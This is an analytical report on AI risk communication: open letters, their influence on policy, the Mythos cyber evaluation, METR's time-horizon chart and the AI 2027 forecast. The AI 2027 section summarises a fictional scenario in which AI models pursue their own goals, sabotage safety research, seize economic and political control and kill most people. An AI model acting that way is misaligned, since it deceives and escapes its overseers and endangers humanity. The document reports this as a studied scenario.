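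An open letter can lead researchers to speak up by revealing what their colleagues think, even if it contains no new information about AI. Suppose 60 out of 100 researchers privately think AI could cause a catastrophe, but each guesses that only ten colleagues agree and would speak up only if at least 30 others did. Nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm the guess. If an organiser then collects 40 names in private and publishes them all at once, none of the 40 has to go first, and the other 20 can see that enough of their colleagues share their view for them to speak too.

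Outsiders can also use the list. A journalist can report a fear of extinction as the view of named scientists, and an official who raises it in a meeting can cite the heads of the companies. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that making such views common knowledge is worthwhile even without requesting a particular policy. The campaign group ControlAI later collected British parliamentarians' signatures on its own statement.

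A short statement attracts many signatories partly because it leaves out what they disagree about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the 2025 call for a "prohibition", but said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Other signatories presumably wanted an actual ban. Signatories of the 2026 declaration agree only "with the spirit" of its principles, which may explain why Mustafa Suleyman could sign it a few months after setting up a superintelligence team at Microsoft.

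Asking for more also changes who will sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, but were not among the announced signatories of the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. To turn that prohibition into law, people working on policy would first have to define superintelligence and decide who judges whether scientists have reached a consensus, because the statement does neither.

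A list of names also doesn't show what share of experts hold a view, only that many people do. Surveys are better for that. In one often-quoted survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That is high enough to justify the one-sentence statement of 2023, but it also means that at least half the respondents thought such an outcome very unlikely.

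### What followed in 2023

Politicians paid far more attention to AI in the months after the first two texts appeared. In a few cases they said that a text had influenced them, but in most cases the only evidence of influence is the timing.

The most explicit acknowledgement of the pause letter came from twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. On 17 April, according to The Hindu's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), they called for a global summit. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements" but accepted the letter's "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They also promised rules in the Act for foundation models, meaning large models that people can adapt to many purposes.

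So these lawmakers treated the letter as a reason to act but passed over its main demand. Dragoş Tudorache, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but was another signal that the subject needed attention. The lawmakers also wrote that the arrival of powerful AI systems, and the public's access to them, had prompted them to reflect on their work. EU governments had already included general-purpose AI in their common position on the Act in December 2022, three months before the letter. The letter therefore did not start the discussion, though it may have made the rules on foundation models stronger or sped up agreement on them.

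A staff member at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, later wrote in a personal capacity that the Future of Life Institute seemed to have complemented The Future Society, a policy group also active in Brussels. In this person's view, the institute's public steps, such as the pause letter, started a conversation and gave policymakers context, which made The Future Society's policy talks more productive despite some controversy. One would expect this division of labour from Kingdon's model, with one group raising the problem and another bringing proposals. But the comment is a funder's impression of groups it approved of, not an account from the policymakers or The Future Society.

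In Washington the links are mostly weaker. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, but only the timing connects that meeting with the letter. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, senators asked about the proposed pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October. Bruce Reed, one of his senior aides, told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI at Camp David, where Reagan had watched *The Day After*. Reed's remark is no better evidence of cause than Reagan's diary, but it shows how many things can be credited with the same decision.

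Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the one-sentence statement almost immediately. He shared it online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", as reported in STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The statement clearly prompted this response, but Sunak was already interested in the subject. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and that they discussed risks including existential threats.

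On 7 June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the countries attending agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The summit resembled what the twelve European lawmakers had asked for in April, and the announcement came eight days after the statement on extinction, but no participant seems to have said that either text led to it. When Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, described its background to MPs on a UK Parliament committee a week after it ended, he pointed instead to extraordinary investment in AI, the interest this had created among the public and policymakers, and the very powerful systems that existed by that summer. The letters probably added to the interest, but Clifford's account gives no reason to think the summit depended on them.

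The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited the statement more directly. ANSA (2023) reported that in a speech on 13 September she recalled the warning about extinction by "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" as she called for a global panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. She used the statement as its organisers had intended, as proof that serious people held the view. But citing it in a speech is far from adopting a rule, and she may have chosen the quotation to support a proposal she already favoured.

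Most of this belongs to the sixth link in the chain, where lawmakers take up an issue. Only the AI Act became binding law, and it was already under negotiation. Britain kept what Hayward called a light-touch approach, in which existing regulators applied general principles to AI.

### Experiments on expert consensus

The gateway belief model is a psychological theory of why expert agreement might persuade the wider public. According to the model, when people learn that most experts agree on something, they raise their estimate of the agreement. This changes their own beliefs and feelings, which makes them more willing to support action. Experiments on climate change suggest that telling people that scientists agree corrects their ideas of what scientists think, but has much less effect on their support for public action.

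*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments that applied the model to AI. Messages about a scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree. This indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness, through more favourable beliefs and greater hope. The effect through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, while the effect through hope was stronger among people who thought they do.

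These experiments concerned AI that benefits society, so they offer little guidance on warnings. A message about extinction would presumably work through fear, if it worked at all, and fear can also make people feel helpless. Even for beneficial AI, the researchers randomized only the message, so the evidence for the later steps, from estimated consensus through hope to support, is correlational. An open letter also differs from the messages psychologists usually test, because a list of signatories does not show readers that most experts agree.

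### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics objected to the pause letter within days. Its first footnote cites a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, and that paper's listed authors, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, issued a statement rejecting the letter. They thought it focused on imagined future systems and neglected the people companies were already harming with AI. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a similar criticism from an editorial the journal Nature published that June: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

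In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out a fuller version for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but object to reasoning that multiplies a small, uncertain chance of extinction by the value of all future generations, which gives a result so large that no present injustice can outweigh it. They also think the focus on long-term risks suits AI companies, because research on superintelligence costs them little while rules on discrimination or working conditions could cost them a lot.

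Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) connect the 2023 letters to von der Leyen's speech and to SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill would have required safety testing of the most advanced models and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who say that such proposals steer the American debate towards speculative threats and away from the problems AI is already causing.

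Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the criticism into steps and find several unsupported. For instance, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral assessment. The paper is right that the critics have shown little causal evidence, but this does not prove them wrong.

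One testable version of the criticism is that people who hear about extinction become less concerned about immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. In the first study, participants then rated what harm AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter, and in the third they rated all three.

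The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall. They rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller rise was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. (Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance.)

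The only sign of distraction came from the second study. People who had read about extinction rated immediate harms 0.42 points lower, on a ten-point scale, for how much they would matter. After the correction, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third study, each of the 4,800 participants answered questions about every type of risk. The difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, indistinguishable from zero. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

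This is good evidence that a single set of headlines doesn't have a large effect on individual concern, but it can't rule out a small effect, or an effect from years of coverage. The larger limitation is that concern differs from legislative time, because a respondent can rate both risks highly but a committee can't spend the same hour on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

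Lawmakers' actions after the letters give some indication. The twelve European lawmakers described their rules for foundation models as "complementary" to an Act that already covered high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. In the United States, four senators led nine forums on AI in 2023. Müller and Spielkamp point out that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy had placed a staff member with one of these senators. Yet only one forum was about safeguarding against AI risks such as doomsday scenarios. Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, California's governor signed 17 narrower bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes.

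None of this suggests that the legislature had forgotten present harms, though nobody can say how much more it would have done about them without the letters. The effect on funding is just as hard to judge. Müller and Spielkamp cite 336 million dollars that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. That money was a distraction only if it would otherwise have gone to problems such as biased algorithms. Open Philanthropy also gives heavily to global health and farm animal welfare, so much of the money might have gone there instead.

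## Organisations that inform without asking for a policy

Some non-profits publish data, demonstrations and explanations about AI but, unlike the organisers of those four texts, leave readers to decide what should be done. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the Golden Gate Institute for AI all hope to improve decisions about AI in this way, but they produce different work for different audiences.

### What the three organisations do

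Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It now keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, runs polls and tests new models. It also combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, says the work is for a broad audience that includes policy experts, journalists and AI developers. Its theory of change is that people will make better decisions on average if they know more about AI. Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, but it will describe a policy's consequences. If a law applied to every developer who used more than a certain amount of computing power, Epoch might estimate how many developers it would cover and point out that lawmakers would have to raise the threshold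 to keep that number small.

AI Digest, a project of the American charity Sage, makes interactive explainers and demonstrations that let people see what AI models do instead of reading about it. In its AI Village, several AI agents pursue goals together while the public watches. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, a funding appeal from June 2025, describes a team of three with about 15,000 newsletter subscribers. The team wrote mainly for educated people interested in AI and for policy professionals. They expected to affect governments mostly indirectly, through experts, the news media and the public, partly because advisers had told them a broader audience would give them more influence on policy in the long run.

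The Golden Gate Institute for AI started in 2025 in response to experts contradicting each other. That spring, AI 2027, a scenario with specific dates, projected superintelligence within about three years, while a podcast interview with two Epoch researchers was titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) Steve Newman, who co-founded the start-up that became Google Docs, wrote in Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* that after 40 years in technology he couldn't tell how the two projections were related. Both groups knew the data well, so more data would not obviously have helped. The institute therefore brings together people who disagree, mainly at an annual conference called The Curve, and publishes accounts of where they differ and why. It describes its audience as leaders, and many of the people at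 its events work at AI companies or Washington think tanks.

These groups' funding is less varied than their methods. Epoch AI lists its donations of 70,000 dollars or more. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given it 47.8 million dollars since 2022, about 96% of the total for which Epoch gives amounts. That includes 22.7 million in October 2026. Open Philanthropy also gave AI Digest 550,000 dollars in the year before its appeal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027 and advises the AI Village, pledged another 100,000. The Golden Gate Institute's launch announcement and mission page don't name any funders.

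### Splitting the question about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release widely. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to 100 million dollars in credits.

People immediately disagreed about whether Mythos was terrifying or hype. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an early reaction that it "smells overhyped to me". Within days, Wiblin's organisation, 80,000 Hours, released an explainer video that critics called alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin replied, "I'm 50/50 on that."

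Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. The review distinguishes two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner would not allow.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Even the low end of the Mythos interval is ahead of the trend, so the jump was probably real, though its size is very uncertain. Epoch also found two reasons why people had thought the models were about equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was much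 weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and several tests were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher.

Anthropic itself supplied some of the scores, including those on one of the four tests that contributed most to the jump. But the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

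Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that nobody could say how much better it was than earlier models on the same budget. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and more searching finds more flaws even if the tools are no better. A start-up called AISLE reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though this is weak evidence because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it. The maintainers of curl, a code library they had already checked with several AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos.

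If AI can write exploits more easily, companies have less time to fix a flaw once somebody knows about it. If much of the surge in discoveries came from spending, defenders could have found many of the same flaws with models they already had. Epoch draws the first conclusion and takes no position on whether Anthropic should have restricted the model.

Neither "terrifying" nor "overhyped" fits this result. The review is a good example of measured communication, but its text and main chart give 7 months without the interval, which is in a footnote that most people who repeat the figure won't see. The review also took two months, though part of that delay was unavoidable because some of the tests that separated Mythos from GPT-5.5 came out only after the first comparisons.

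### A chart that travels without its caveats

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known chart of AI progress. It shows how the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has grown since 2019. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI model try each task several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

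The curve has a simple form. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *h* is the horizon, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

where *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. Take a model with a horizon of four hours and suppose that *b* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-hour task. An employer who needed work to be right four times out of five would call this a one-hour model.

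The 50% is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near the horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take far more tasks. One of its researchers estimates that it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length.

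The horizon measures how long tasks take a human, though people also often take it to be how long an AI can work on its own. Models usually finish much faster. The human times are those of a newcomer, since the tasks need no knowledge of a particular project. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. One of the chart's main authors, writing for METR (2026), lists among its limitations that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the model has to use a computer by looking at the screen.

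The same author complains that people overstate the chart's precision. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* gives part of the reason, which is that the best models progressed between one and four hours in 2025, and only 14 of the original tasks fell in that range. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

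METR's chart is much stronger evidence that time horizons are growing exponentially than that any single horizon, such as five hours, is accurate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible kind of systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

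On 20 November 2026 METR published new figures based on longer and harder tasks, because its old task set had become unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had reported.

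Other people drop many of these qualifications when they repeat the results. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* described the doubling of task length as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months. But a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as good in any general sense, and equal multiples of length don't represent equal progress even on METR's own tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

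The headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, published after the November update, left out the 50% success rate. It also overstated the length of the work, since 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days. The rest of the headline did report that AI "still fails the judgment test", the caveat METR most wanted people to notice.

In the update's title, METR also warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Long tasks are expensive to build and to time. Companies can also train their models on any task that a computer can score, so scores on such tasks tend to overstate the models' abilities. METR therefore added work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of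 the designs useful. They rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Verbal grades can't be plotted as a curve or given a doubling time, so results on easily scored tasks will probably keep getting most of the attention.

Other data from November suggest that the difference between the two kinds of work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared what OpenAI and Google reported about AI in their own work with time horizons estimated by combining METR's chart with Epoch's index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the estimates were extrapolations and not METR's measurements, the comparison is better evidence about the risks of extrapolating from the chart than about the chart itself. Epoch's results also suggest a large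 difference. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its index.

### Whether an organisation can be neutral

A group that never recommends a policy still influences what its readers worry about by choosing what to measure. METR measures software and research tasks because AI that can do them might speed up the development of AI. A chart of household tasks could be just as accurate and would worry readers much less. The METR researcher who listed the limitations of METR's chart put one 2025 model's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

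AI Digest likewise starts by forecasting which capabilities will matter most, and it lists deception and speeding up AI research among them in its funding appeal. In the announcement for the Golden Gate Institute, Newman promises to reconcile conflicting views, but also gives the failure to adopt "basic transparency measures" as an example of a bad decision. That is a view about policy, though many people on different sides would agree with it.

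A fairer test of neutrality is whether an organisation publishes results that are inconvenient for each side, including its own. Epoch does reasonably well. Its Mythos review disappointed both those who thought the claimed danger was marketing and those who took Anthropic's whole claim at face value, and Hong's test showed the limits of Epoch's own index.

Epoch's most serious loss of trust came from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI commissioned it, but Epoch disclosed this funding only to those contributing mathematicians who asked. OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems. In December 2024 it announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. A company that can see a test can prepare its models for it, perhaps without meaning to, and outsiders had no good way to rule this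 out.

In *What is Epoch?*, Sevilla calls the failure to tell everyone a mistake, and accepts that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence" in its models' results. Epoch promised to keep ownership of its future tests, offer AI companies equitable access and tell all contributors who was paying. It had already shown some independence in April 2025, when it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public and reported a score of about 10%, though differences in the testing may explain part of the gap with OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI was still a client in 2026, when it paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data. Epoch's published criteria for accepting such work now include full editorial independence, which they did not in 2025.

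The second dispute arose in 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for training AI to automate jobs. Some people in AI safety took this as confirmation that Epoch's research had been helping companies build more powerful AI. Epoch replied that its staff hold differing opinions and naturally sometimes leave to act on them. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety.

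That answers the charge that Epoch secretly favours one side, but it doesn't fully answer the critics' deeper worry that good data on AI progress helps anyone who wants to speed it up. Epoch accepts this. It describes itself as neutral on whether advancing AI is good, and will do work that advances AI if the main purpose is to improve public understanding. Someone who thinks faster progress is dangerous can agree that all of Epoch's figures are accurate and still object to that policy. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that it will then have more money when its work matters most. It discloses this, but still gains financially if the industry it measures does well.

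Evaluators who want access to a company's internal information have to accept other limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but had the right to redact anything non-public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded from the redacted evidence, but they cannot check that evidence themselves. Epoch has been wary of testing unreleased models because a confidentiality agreement could stop it from sharing what it learned.

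### Counting anecdotes

Organisations that give away information online rarely find out what people do with it. In its funding appeal, AI Digest gives a hypothetical example of the success it hopes for. A White House aide uses one of its charts in a conversation with a top official, which changes the official's view and later leads to a different decision. The conversation might last a minute, and AI Digest would probably never hear of it.

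AI Digest therefore planned to collect "importance-weighted anecdotes", which are reports of people using or endorsing its work, weighted by how much each might matter. It also planned to monitor its general reach without trying to maximise page views. This avoids the "vanity metrics" that Teles complained about, and it makes sense if one well-placed reader matters more than a million others.

Anecdotes can show that someone used a piece of work and how it reached them. For example, Britain's civil service uses two of AI Digest's pieces in its training on frontier AI, although the team had not written them for officials. This supports the claim that good explainers for a wider audience also reach government.

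A collection of anecdotes can't show how often communication work affects its readers, because nobody knows how many readers did nothing. The sample is also biased, since people who liked a demonstration are more likely to write in than people it misled. If the anecdotes are weighted by importance, the total can depend almost entirely on one uncertain judgment. Suppose AI Digest has 40 anecdotes and gives 39 of them a weight of 1, while one about changing an important official's mind gets 1,000. That one story makes up 96% of the total. If there was a 50% chance that the official would have learned the same thing elsewhere, its weight should be 500, and if the chance was 99%, only 10. AI Digest could narrow this range a little by asking people what they would have used instead, though many would have to guess.

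Its published examples also differ greatly in strength as evidence. A senior White House adviser on AI followed its Twitter account, which shows only possible exposure. Congressional staff saw a video of the AI Village at a panel held by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. That example is closer to a policy decision, but it also shows how easily advocates can use neutral material.

Official bodies have made more direct use of Epoch's work. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned from a large group of experts and published in January 2025, drew on Epoch's data about the computing power used to train AI. Epoch has also advised Britain's technology department and, in 2026, the EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations,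 so officials need estimates like Epoch's to know how many models the rule covers. None of this shows that Epoch changed a rule. Sevilla says that Epoch can't reveal details of regulation that governments are still preparing, so outsiders will find it hardest to trace the advice that is most likely to have affected a law.

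## AI 2027, a dated scenario whose dates moved

Many people who would never consult a database of AI models will read a story about the near future. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published one on a website called *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes, in steps of a few months or less, how AI could go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence. A panel beside the text shows figures such as computing power and company revenue, and supplements explain the reasoning behind the forecasts.

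The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly. He wrote the scenario mainly with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the research institute RAND, and Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

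The authors wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accurate prediction, which makes it public sense-making rather than advocacy. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland gave two reasons for writing a story. First, people often say that AI might take over without working out what would happen, and a detailed account gives others something definite to dispute. Second, a story feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument, and more people will finish it.

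### The plot and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals and focuses on building AI that can do AI research. By early 2026 its models help it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. In early 2027 the models can do nearly all of its coding, and China steals one. Each generation of models then speeds up work on the next, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence.

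Meanwhile the models develop goals of their own. Staff find signs that one of them is sabotaging safety research, somebody leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. The models build successors that share their goals, gradually take control of the economy and the government, and in 2030 kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, although nobody can be sure at the time. Humanity survives, but a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power.

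Lifland told AXRP that a single ending might have made the authors look more certain than they were. They also tried to write a better ending, in which the company gets more than a few months to solve the problem, but couldn't make the international politics seem realistic.

### Who read it

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 views of an interview that Kokotajlo and Alexander gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A year later Rodriguez and Cox wrote that "millions" had read the scenario. But not everyone who visits the website reads the scenario, especially since it is about 70 pages long, and neither source estimates how many people finished it.

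The best-known reader of AI 2027 is the American vice president, JD Vance. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it, and Axios' *First look* (2026) also names him as a reader. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause.

People who wanted a pause disagreed about whether Vance's response was good news. Some thought the scenario had failed, since he saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others were pleased that the vice president had not dismissed the idea. But Douthat had brought up the pause, and American officials had worried about technological competition with China for more than a decade. The plot, in which a Chinese company is close behind, could persuade one reader that AI development should slow down and another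 that it should speed up.

Vance read the scenario, so it reached about as influential a reader as its authors could have hoped for. But nobody seems to have published evidence that it influenced him, such as a memo that cites it or an aide's account of a decision it changed.

### The most likely year and the median

The year in the title has caused most of the trouble. A forecast of when AGI will arrive spreads probability over many years, and there is more than one way to sum it up. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived. These can be far apart, as in this invented forecast:

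| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 14% | 19% |
| 2028 | 11% | 30% |
| 2029 | 9% | 39% |
| 2030 | 7% | 46% |
| 2031 | 6% | 52% |
| 2032 to 2040 | 28%, or about 3% a year | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

Suppose a forecast of when AGI will arrive has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2031. Someone who held this forecast could call a scenario "AI 2027" because no other year is more likely, and still give AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by the end of that year. A reader who sees only the title cannot know this. If a newspaper later learned that the forecaster's median was 2031, it might report a four-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

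Suppose that 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The first two rows drop out, and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion to total 100% again. The mode moves to 2028 and the median to 2034. The forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed, but the predicted date will seem to keep receding.

Forecasts of AGI have this lopsided shape partly because many things could delay progress. The authors give the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None is likely by itself, so a scenario that follows the most likely course at each step leaves them all out. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

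The authors disclosed the difference at the start. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his mode "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander and others on the team had later medians, and he suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning they saw roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast.

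Much of this was lost as the scenario spread. The page introducing *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) carries the line "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". It was only on 22 November 2025 that the team added a paragraph to the scenario's opening page saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Lifland told AXRP that the name made people focus on the date more than the team expected.

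### Revisions in both directions

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
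| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The Guardian reported the change under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian and several other papers exaggerated the delay by comparing the old mode with new medians. It says the papers also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from running a new forecasting model with Lifland's settings. The group admits that it hadn't made its old medians or its new mode easy to find.

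The forecasts then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers the automated coder, a milestone on the way to AGI at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 4 months instead of the 5.5 the forecasters had assumed. The next update, published after a further scenario in July 2026, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

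Even so, in an AXRP interview released in August 2026, Lifland gives roughly the January figures, though with a warning that the dates might soon get earlier. A listener who wanted the current forecast would have heard an old one.

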